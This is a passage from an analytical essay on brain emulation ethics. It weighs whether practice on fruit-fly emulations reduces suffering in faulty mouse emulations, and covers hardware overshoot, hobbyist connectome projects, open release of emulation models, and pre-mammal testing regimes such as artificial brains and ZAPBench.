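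Other people would also have to believe what the emulation told them. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey generally expected the public to greatly underestimate how much welfare digital minds are capable of. That question was about machine-learning systems, but people may find it easier to believe an emulation that shares a dead relative's memories and sense of humour. Human emulations would therefore probably have better protection than mouse emulations, although how much better would depend on whether courts and companies gave their reports any weight.

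If developers do listen, the rejoinder is stronger for humans than for mice. An emulated person whose pain failed to stop could tell them within minutes, so they would probably find the fault before mass use, with or without practice on flies. In a mouse, the same fault might pass every test and persist through routine use. Human reports might eventually lead developers to look for it in mice, but on Schons's optimistic estimates the first convincing mouse emulation would arrive in the 2030s and the first human one in the late 2040s. Researchers could run faulty mouse emulations for ten years or more before an emulated person could report the fault.

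## Whether success with flies brings mammalian runs sooner

The comparison between starting with flies and starting with mice has so far not considered when the first mouse runs would happen. A convincing fly emulation could attract funding and bring those runs forward, but years of work on flies could also delay them. Premise 5 of the practice argument, that nothing later cancels the saving, depends partly on the effects of such a change in timing.

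An earlier start does not by itself add suffering. Suppose researchers would do a million routine mouse runs a year, each 1% as harmful as a faulty run. Starting a year early could add as much harm as 10,000 faulty runs, 40 times the 250 that practice prevented in the 100-fault example. But if researchers had a fixed list of drugs to test, they would do the same runs a year sooner and add no harm. Some runs would also replace experiments on living mice. Timing probably matters more for its effect on how well developers can find faults when they start and how many copies they can afford to run.

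### Money and plans for the mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues expect validated emulations of small animals to help justify investment in emulating mammals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. One well-funded company could change the timetable in a field that small.

Eon Systems, which released the video of a virtual fly in March 2026, is the clearest example. It plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Untapped Ventures, an investor in Eon, repeats the two-year goal in a post about its investment and lists the fly experiments among the company's successes. It also praises Eon's staff and microscopy, so the post doesn't show that the investment depended on the fly experiments.

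Eon does not mention a mouse in its announcement of the fly. Andregg calls the fly just the beginning and then talks about uploading people, in part to help them keep up with superintelligent AI. A company that believes it is racing AI has a reason to hurry, and it might save time by testing less.

Two years looks far too short to make a faithful copy of a mouse's brain, since researchers have mapped only about 0.2% of one. But a company can fail to make a faithful copy and still run many bad ones. It could fill the gaps in the map with averages, connect the result to a virtual body with trained controllers, and show a mouse running about. Andregg called Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal". Two days later, Eon Systems cautioned that the fly did not prove that wiring alone could reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour. A mouse built to the same standard would almost certainly be faulty.

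The fly's influence is harder to find elsewhere. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that Google is working with researchers on maps of fish and mouse brains. However, mouse mapping was under way before the male fly map came out. Fly work can also delay mouse emulation. If 100 of the field's 500 people spent five years on flies, they would use as much labour as the whole field supplies in a year. If the fly emulation then failed its tests, investors might delay mouse emulation further.

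### How delay can leave cheap computers waiting

Delay may not be safer, because computers get cheaper while neuroscientists work. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) explores what this could mean for human emulation. Sandberg drew random values for the unknown quantities, calculated the result, and repeated the process to generate 100,000 scenarios and see how often each result occurred.

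In each scenario, emulation requires enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working emulation. The model draws the level of detail an emulation needs, which determines the required computing power, $C$. It also draws a budget, $B$, of between a million and a billion dollars, and a curve, $M(t)$, for the computing power a dollar buys in year $t$. The hardware is ready when $M(t) \times B$ reaches $C$.

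Serious work on scanning starts at some point within 30 years and takes about a decade. Neuroscience starts at the same time, but Sandberg gives it a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because it is the hardest part to estimate. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

The median arrival date was 2064, excluding the 20% of scenarios in which computers never became powerful enough. Hardware came last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

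How many emulations can be run when the method first works depends greatly on whether hardware, neuroscience or scanning comes last. Sandberg measures this as "overshoot", the number of emulations that a million dollars can run at that moment. If hardware comes last, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford a single copy. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, overshoot is higher because computers have kept improving in the meantime. Half the scenarios cluster below 1,000, but a quarter reach several billion or more. Sandberg is unsure how plausible the extreme cases are, since they require both an unexpectedly simple brain and a late breakthrough.

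Emulations of small animals also give less warning of human emulation when neuroscience is the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is hardware, people will see working emulations of small animals well before anyone can afford a human one. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress.

The percentages depend heavily on Sandberg's assumptions. With an older set of data on computing, neuroscience came last in 51% of scenarios and hardware in only 32%. When he fitted a simple exponential curve, which rose more slowly, hardware usually came last and overshoots were mild. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson mainly objected that an earlier version had the cost of computing fall to a floor by about 2040 and stay there. Once prices stop falling, further delay adds no surplus. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warns that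 most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation needs. If one that Sandberg left out came last, computers would have even longer to improve before emulation became possible.

In a model like this, faster neuroscience can reduce the danger. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, a project can afford the hardware for one emulation in 2040, and the neuroscience is ready in 2060. By then, the same money would pay for about 1,000 copies. If practice on flies brought the neuroscience forward to 2050, it would pay for only 32 copies. If the hardware came last instead, in 2060, finishing the neuroscience ten years early would not bring the first run forward, but it would give developers ten more years to test the method on smaller animals.

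A bigger budget, by contrast, makes the hardware affordable sooner. If hardware prices fell at the same rate, a project with 1,000 times the budget could start about 20 years earlier, but it would have only enough computing power for one copy.

Sandberg's model is about humans, and a mouse is much closer to the case that produces a surplus. If the computing power needed is proportional to the number of neurons, the 2026 estimates for a human imply that emulating one mouse would take the equivalent of about 8 to 33 H100 chips, which a company can already rent. But most of the mouse's wiring is still unmapped, and nobody can reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure. If renting the chips costs $16 to $65 an hour, a million dollars would pay for roughly 15,000 to 62,000 hours of mouse emulation. If prices keep halving every two years, the same money would pay for 32 times as many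 hours in ten years.

### When delay helps and when it harms

Delay helps if developers use the time to improve their tests, or the rules that predict a neuron's activity from its structure. Whether this outweighs the surplus depends on how they decide when to stop running mice. If they stop as soon as they have found the faults, cheap computing does little harm and better tests mean fewer faulty runs. But if they spend their whole budget however cheap a run becomes, the number of faulty runs after a delay of $t$ years is proportional to

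$$q(t)\,2^{t/2}$$

where $q(t)$ is the share of runs that are faulty. After ten years, this share would have to be 32 times smaller just to break even. If half of all runs would have been faulty without the delay, fewer than one in 64 could be faulty after it.

Running many copies at once also means that more of them suffer before anyone notices a fault. If a fault goes unnoticed for a week, a laboratory running one mouse continuously accumulates 168 hours of faulty experience, while a laboratory running 10,000 accumulates 1.68 million hours, or about 190 years. Developers could avoid this by testing a single copy first, but they would have to leave most of their computers idle or use them for something else.

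### Fly models on home computers

The public began experimenting with the male fly's connectome almost as soon as it was released. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and their partners published this brain map on 3 September 2026, after about ten years of work. Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a model of it controlling a fly in the game Minecraft, according to *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

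Gizmodo reports that the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced on 6 September that he was training a fly-brain model to play Doom. The next day, Jessica Paquette posted a video of one playing Super Mario 64, with code written entirely by an AI model. By 12 September, Wormuth's model had played Doom more than 6,000 times without beating it, according to TweakTown's *Google's mapped fruit fly brain has played Doom more than 6,000 times* (2026). *Fly Brain Connectome Used To Trade Stocks And Play Games* (Posch, 2026) notes that Wormuth also used the map's reward circuits to trade cryptocurrency, but had not checked whether the model traded well.

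*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a builder's detailed account of one such system, describes a model of all 166,700 neurons connected to a webcam and a small walking machine. The model uses the same simple spiking neurons as Shiu and colleagues' model, with the same values for every cell. It runs at 1.46 times real time on a single consumer graphics card.

In a living fly, cells in the first stages of vision pass on smoothly varying voltages. The builder acknowledges that the model treats them as spiking cells and that the signal from the eye dies out in the medulla, an early processing stage. The builder gets round this by feeding current directly into the cells that detect motion and approaching objects. The Doom and Mario projects feed their pictures in at an earlier stage and add current to keep cells active, but cells further in still respond weakly or not at all, so the Doom fly may hardly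 have seen the game.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* also describes a fault that resembles a small seizure. Any stimulus above about 7 millivolts sets off a loop of roughly 410 cells in areas that handle smell and learning. These cells then fire without stopping, about 400 times a second, which is close to the fastest rate their recovery time allows. Their activity keeps the rest of the network firing at about 12 spikes a second. To control runaway activity in their fly model, Huang and colleagues added synapses that weaken with heavy use. Such synapses might help here too.

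Other projects involve much less simulation. *FlyJack*, a blackjack game that runs in a web browser, uses the older female map. For each decision, it replays one of five simulations that its maker ran in advance, and the leg movements are scripted. The synapses never change, and the only part that learned is a simple readout that chooses whether to take another card.

Mineault denied that anyone had uploaded a fly. He also wrote that the virtual brains were not conscious and that nobody was torturing them, a worry someone had raised on Reddit. His main evidence was that most of the projects did not complete a loop from sensation to action. That is a good reason to deny that anyone had copied a fly, but a weaker reason to deny that the models felt anything, because a brain that has lost contact with its body might still dream. The better reason to doubt that they felt anything is that the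 models are crude, with identical neurons, little of the brain's chemistry and a visual pathway that becomes inactive. Andregg was less certain about Eon's fly, which uses a similar brain model. He said that nobody knows what it experiences, and that Eon was working to give it a rich environment.

Not everyone who can run a fly emulation will make that effort. Whenever Wormuth's fly took damage in the game, the software stimulated two dopamine cells of a type that helps signal punishment in living flies. game.press' *FLYBRAIN LAB* advertises a game in which players train a digitised fly brain with two buttons, one for dopamine and one for shocks. The advertisement gives the number of neurons but does not explain how the game simulates them.

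The September projects are good evidence about speed, though poor evidence about suffering. The neuron model had been public since 2024, and hobbyists were already using the female map. By March 2026 a programmer called snedea had put a simplified version of the model in a web browser as *FlyBrain*, where visitors could feed the fly or startle it by touching it. Once the male map was also public, a hobbyist needed only a graphics card and some code, which an AI model could write.

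An emulated mouse would be harder to run at home, though perhaps not hard enough to keep hobbyists away. At the 2026 estimates, it could play 6,000 ten-minute games for between $16,000 and $65,000 in total, which a small company or a popular livestreamer could afford.

### Open release and who gets to run a mouse

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) considered whether open development would make emulation safer, focusing mainly on catastrophic effects on human society. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. This fits the point about surplus computing power. They also thought that openness would make emulation safer if people could secure the computers that run it, but might make it more dangerous if computers were always easy to break into. They tentatively favoured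 open science and open-source software.

The safer choice for society can be worse for the emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist from the start. But a large first population of poorly understood copies is close to the worst case for someone worried about faulty runs.

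Their condition about security also does not fully apply to mice. A secure computer protects an emulated mouse from thieves but not from the computer's owner. If anyone can download the emulated mouse, secure computers may even make mistreatment harder to detect.

Openness could still spare mice some suffering. In the 100-fault example, a team that has practised on flies needs another 250 faulty mouse runs. Ten such teams would need 2,500 between them if they worked in secret, but might need little more than 250 if they published every fault they found. Openness also lets outsiders find problems that the developers missed or preferred not to mention. Mineault could inspect the workings of some of the September demonstrations because their makers had published the code.

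But in this example openness prevents at most 2,250 faulty runs, so publishing the emulated mouse would do more harm than good if outsiders who downloaded it caused more than that. A project that ran mice as often as the Doom fly played would pass that number within about three days.

Developers who publish a mouse emulation can shut down their own runs, but they cannot recall other people's copies, and a repair to the pain system helps only the copies whose owners install it. A promise about how to treat the animal would not bind the people who download it either. The maker of *FlyJack* used Eon's version of the fly model but was not bound by Andregg's commitment to a rich environment.

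Developers could publish their tracing software, test procedures and lists of faults but withhold the wiring and fitted values of the finished mouse emulation. Since the methods for running a fly are already public, a mouse's wiring map is the main thing that outsiders lack. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the researchers who mapped the male fly released their map openly. If the laboratories that map a whole mouse do the same, they will give up the most practical way to limit who runs a mouse emulation.

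Keeping the map private would not be easy either. The raw images of a mouse's brain could fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and would be very hard to steal. The finished model would be far smaller. If synapses are also proportional to neurons, the human figure of 170 trillion synapses implies about 140 billion for a mouse. At eight bytes each, they would take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A single theft could spread the model as widely as publication would, so a laboratory that withholds it also has to keep its computers secure.

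## Other ways to find faults, and tests to pass before a mammal is run

Once a mouse emulation exists, its makers may be unable to control who runs it, so they need to find as many faults as possible beforehand. They can find some faults without emulating a whole worm or fly. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggests testing the methods on artificial brains, on circuits that researchers have already measured, and on parts of brains. These tests all carry less risk of suffering than emulating a whole animal.

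### Artificial brains

Developers can't check a fly model's values directly, because nobody knows the true strength of every synapse in a real fly. They can test their reconstruction software on an artificial brain, where the true values are known. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a program called NETMORPH, which simulates how neurons grow branches and connect. Developers can cut the resulting network into virtual slices, give only the slices to the software, and compare the network it recovers with the original. Repeating this on many artificial brains shows how often the software makes mistakes.

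The Carboncopies Foundation is building a contest, the Brain Emulation Challenge, on the same idea. Its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), explains that the organisers grow a network with an extended version of NETMORPH, tune its synapses and train it to perform a secret function. They then simulate experiments on it, including electron microscopy and electrode recordings, and can add noise. Entrants receive only the data and have to build a working copy. The main score depends on whether the copy performs the secret function, and secondary scores depend on how well its activity and structure match the original. *Carboncopies Research*, the foundation's overview of its projects, adds that each round will use more realistic and complex data so that entrants can debug their methods in steps.

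Artificial brains are especially good for finding calibration failures. If synapse strengths of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both fit the recordings, the organisers can look up which is right. Artificial brains can also reveal crashes caused by arithmetic or feedback loops, but they can't reveal a broken link to a body unless the organisers simulate a body too.

Artificial test data are much worse at revealing fidelity errors, because they contain only what their designers thought to include. If the designers did not know about neuropeptides, a copy without them could get full marks. Designers could add a secret chemical signal for entrants to find, but this would test the entrants' search methods without revealing what models of real brains lack. The Carboncopies Foundation accepts that success on artificial data does not guarantee success on biological data.

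### Measured circuits and parts of brains

Researchers need real tissue to find parts that nobody has thought of. Sandberg and Bostrom propose collecting "ground truth models", biological systems whose behaviour is already known. Researchers would scan such a system, use the images to predict how it works, and compare the prediction with their measurements.

The circuit that produces a rhythm in a lobster's stomach is a good test case. It has only about 30 neurons, keeps working outside the animal, and changes its rhythm when exposed to certain neuropeptides. A model that omits neuropeptides would fail to reproduce those changes, so the circuit could reveal this fidelity error without a whole animal or a body. It could also reveal calibration failures and some crashes, but researchers would have to test more than the normal rhythm, because models with very different parameter values can produce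 it.

A partial emulation copies one part of an individual's nervous system. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the retina promising because it is accessible, well studied and not too complex. It takes in light and sends signals along the optic nerve, so developers can test an emulated retina without a body. All three kinds of failure could appear in it, but the only crashes would be those that its own circuits or the software can cause.

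The retina could also come from a mouse. Emulating it would expose some faults that arise only when emulating mammals, and a retina on its own is very unlikely to feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest continuing with the brain's visual relay and then the visual cortex, since each would receive fairly well-defined input from the previous stage.

This would be harder to do for the parts of the brain most involved in suffering. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that even heavily studied regions, such as the hippocampus, may be difficult to emulate because researchers know too little about their inputs, outputs and function. The same problem applies to the amygdala, which is important in fear. If developers don't know what signals it normally receives, they can't easily tell whether an isolated copy is behaving normally.

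The spinal cord may be an exception. Many signals from the skin pass through it on their way to the brain, and a loss of inhibition there can make a light touch painful. Developers could emulate a segment of a mouse's spinal cord, with no brain attached to feel pain, then simulate a light touch and check whether the segment sends the kind of signal that normally follows an injury.

Other faults appear only in a whole animal with a body. Hunger, sleep and alarm affect many parts of the nervous system at once, and an animal's movements change what it senses next. Developers therefore need to emulate the whole worm to find out whether it stops fleeing after a shock. A partial emulation would also miss some faults in the connection between brain and body. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulated brain given a generic spinal cord might need months of simulated time to adapt, with its body essentially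 paralysed until then. Developers could look for a similar problem in flies by connecting one fly's brain to another's nerve cord.

Emulations of whole worms and flies are therefore still useful, but developers could run them only to look for faults that simpler systems can't reveal. This would reduce the number of fly runs, and so any suffering that practice causes.

### Short runs and runs without pain

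Developers will eventually have to run a whole mouse brain to find the remaining faults that occur only in mammals, but they could begin with very short runs. The Carboncopies Foundation cites evidence that what people report experiencing combines information over roughly 300 to 400 milliseconds. If mice are similar, a 100-millisecond run from a resting state might end before an experience forms.

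A run that short could reveal numerical errors, or neurons that respond wrongly to a flash of light. It could easily miss a seizure that takes a second to build up, and it would miss pain that fails to fade over several hours. Developers could lengthen the runs gradually and stop at the first sign of abnormal activity, but faults that cause lasting distress may be among the last to appear.

Leaving out the body makes a run simpler, but it can make the brain's activity abnormal. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed problems with thinking and perception within a few days. A long run without a body could produce similar problems even if the brain model were perfect.

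Leaving out pain systems, as Sandberg suggested to Live Science, could cause new faults too. Neurons that carry pain signals also connect to cells involved in alertness and movement. Deleting these neurons would remove excitation or inhibition that those cells normally receive, which might cause a seizure or a state never found in a healthy mouse.

It would probably be safer to keep the brain intact and change the simulated body. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, the body causes pain by activating receptors when a force or temperature is excessive, and they suggest that simulating pain from inflammation may be unnecessary. Developers could leave all of these receptors switched off. Local anaesthetic similarly blocks pain from part of a living mouse's body, and the mouse's brain continues to work. Switching off the receptors would prevent pain from the simulated body, but not pain that starts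 in a faulty brain.

### A rule for starting mammalian runs

Practice protects emulated mice only if developers act on the results. A team could find serious faults in its fly emulation and start running mouse emulations anyway, or decide that a convincing video of a fly was a sufficient test. Clark (2026), in *The First whole-brain emulation*, quotes an announcement, apparently about Eon's fly, claiming that if a fly brain can control a simulated body, the mouse becomes a question "of scale, not of kind". Some faults occur only in mammal emulations, which is a good reason to reject that claim.

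A stricter rule would bar any mammalian run until the method had passed tests chosen in advance. Nobody can test a whole mouse emulation without running it, so the first tests would have to use small animals and pieces of mouse tissue. If the method passed, the team could begin short mouse runs, and the results would determine whether it could try longer ones.

In the 2025 state-of-the-field report, Zanichelli and colleagues list seven properties that a model needs at a minimum level to count as a brain emulation: the accuracy of its wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, how its connections change, the detail of each neuron, the chemical signals that adjust activity across the brain, and the precision of its timing. They stress that meeting these criteria does not make a model accurate, so a mouse model could meet all of them and still have badly wrong values.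 The list might be more useful as a warning, since a model with more of these properties is probably more likely to be able to suffer.

They also conclude that the field lacks standardised evaluation criteria. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations, as well as predictions of neural activity. For a rule about mammals, developers would also need to test whether an emulation stays stable over long runs.

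Developers would test the model's predictions of activity on recordings they had held back while fitting it. This would expose many calibration failures, but testing its predictions of the effects of perturbations would expose more, especially if the experiments activated or silenced neurons in combinations absent from the data used to fit it. The pass mark has to be well above the score from simple guessing, since always guessing "no effect" would have scored well in Shiu and colleagues' test of 106 cell types.

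A test of behaviour would again need a random network for comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a demanding test of the body itself, connecting a real animal to it to see whether the animal is fooled. They also propose recording the signals a living animal receives from its senses. Developers could replay the same signals to different versions of an emulation to compare them fairly.

Stability takes a long time to demonstrate. If seizures occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. This falls to 5% when $\lambda T$ is about 3, so a team needs about 300 hours without a seizure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one per 100 hours. For a fly, that would cost about $9 to $39 at the 2026 estimates. The test should include strong stimuli, because the runaway loop in one hobbyist's fly model started only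 when a stimulus was strong enough.

Developers should also repeat these runs with shorter time steps. Linssen and Koene (2025) explain in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that steps that are too long can make neurons fire in false synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

If each of the four tests misses half of all faults, and the misses are independent, only one fault in 16 gets past all four. But if none of the tests includes a threat or an injury, a fault that affects only fear or pain will get past them all.

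Linssen and Koene report that there is no universal set of tests for neural activity or behaviour, and that it is often unclear what score is good enough. They also argue that an emulation should match the original rather than score highly, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By the same reasoning, an accurate copy of an anxious mouse should be anxious, so a rule about when a mammal emulation may be run would not replace limits on what people do to an emulated mouse.

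### What an existing benchmark measures

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for predicting activity across most of a vertebrate's brain. The researchers recorded 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish for about two hours. They held the fish's head still, left its tail free, and exposed it to nine visual conditions, including flashes, rotating patterns and darkness.

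A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next half-minute, in 32 steps. For eight of the conditions, developers can use 70% of the recording to train a model and 10% to choose between versions, and the remaining 20% is for the final test. The ninth condition appears only in the final test. At each step, the error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |\hat{A}_n - A_n|$$

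averaged over many starting times, where $N$ is the number of neurons, $\hat{A}_n$ is the predicted activity of neuron $n$ and $A_n$ is its recorded activity.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared five types of model with two simple guesses. One guess was that each neuron's activity would stay at its recent average, and the other was that the neuron would respond as it did to earlier repeats of the same stimulus. In the first results, from March 2025, the models mostly beat both guesses. But when the models were given only four seconds of activity and had to predict the last of the 32 steps, they beat the guess based on earlier repeats in 53 of 120 runs.

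On ZAPBench, a model that treated every neuron separately did about as well as the best of the others when given four minutes of activity. It had no connections between neurons, so it could not have been an emulation. Lueckmann and colleagues allow any kind of model and put accuracy ahead of biological realism at this stage. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model works like a brain, and ZAPBench by itself would be a poor test to require before running a mammal emulation.

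The condition that developers could not train on was useful because it showed that one type of model had relied on information about the stimulus and did badly when the stimulus was new. However, the benchmark doesn't include injuries or experiments that switch neurons on or off. It also has no natural pass mark, because brain activity is partly random and nobody knows how small a model's error could get.

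ZAPBench should become more informative once researchers finish mapping the same fish's connectome, since they can then test whether a model based on it predicts the fish's brain activity better. Zebrafish also have opioid receptors, which insects lack, so an emulated fish could reveal some faults in pain relief that an emulated fly could not. But a fish may be more likely to suffer than a fly, so researchers would need to weigh the harms and benefits of practising on fish separately.

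### Ethical frameworks for emulation research

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* is specifically about whole brain emulation. Its public summary covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. In it, the foundation calls for anticipating failures and setting up oversight before it is needed, and promises principles for safety review, transparency and accountability. The summary lists no tests that an emulation must pass and sets no separate rule for mammals. The foundation was still developing the framework in December 2025.

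Linssen and Koene, both at Carboncopies, come closer to proposing such a rule. They want legal and ethical standards that recommend a minimum set of tests, and they suggest that regulations could set a minimum acceptable fidelity. But their proposals are about emulated people, so they would not necessarily protect the mice emulated first. Sandberg's principle of analogy applies to animals, but it concerns how to treat an emulated animal, not what a team must show before running one.

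Neither the 2008 roadmap nor the 2025 report contains a rule barring mammalian runs until a method has passed stated tests. A laboratory or funder may have its own unpublished rule, but a shared one would be hard to write while researchers still disagree about which tests to use. Before they agree, a funder could choose its own set of tests and pay for mouse runs only after a team's method had passed them.
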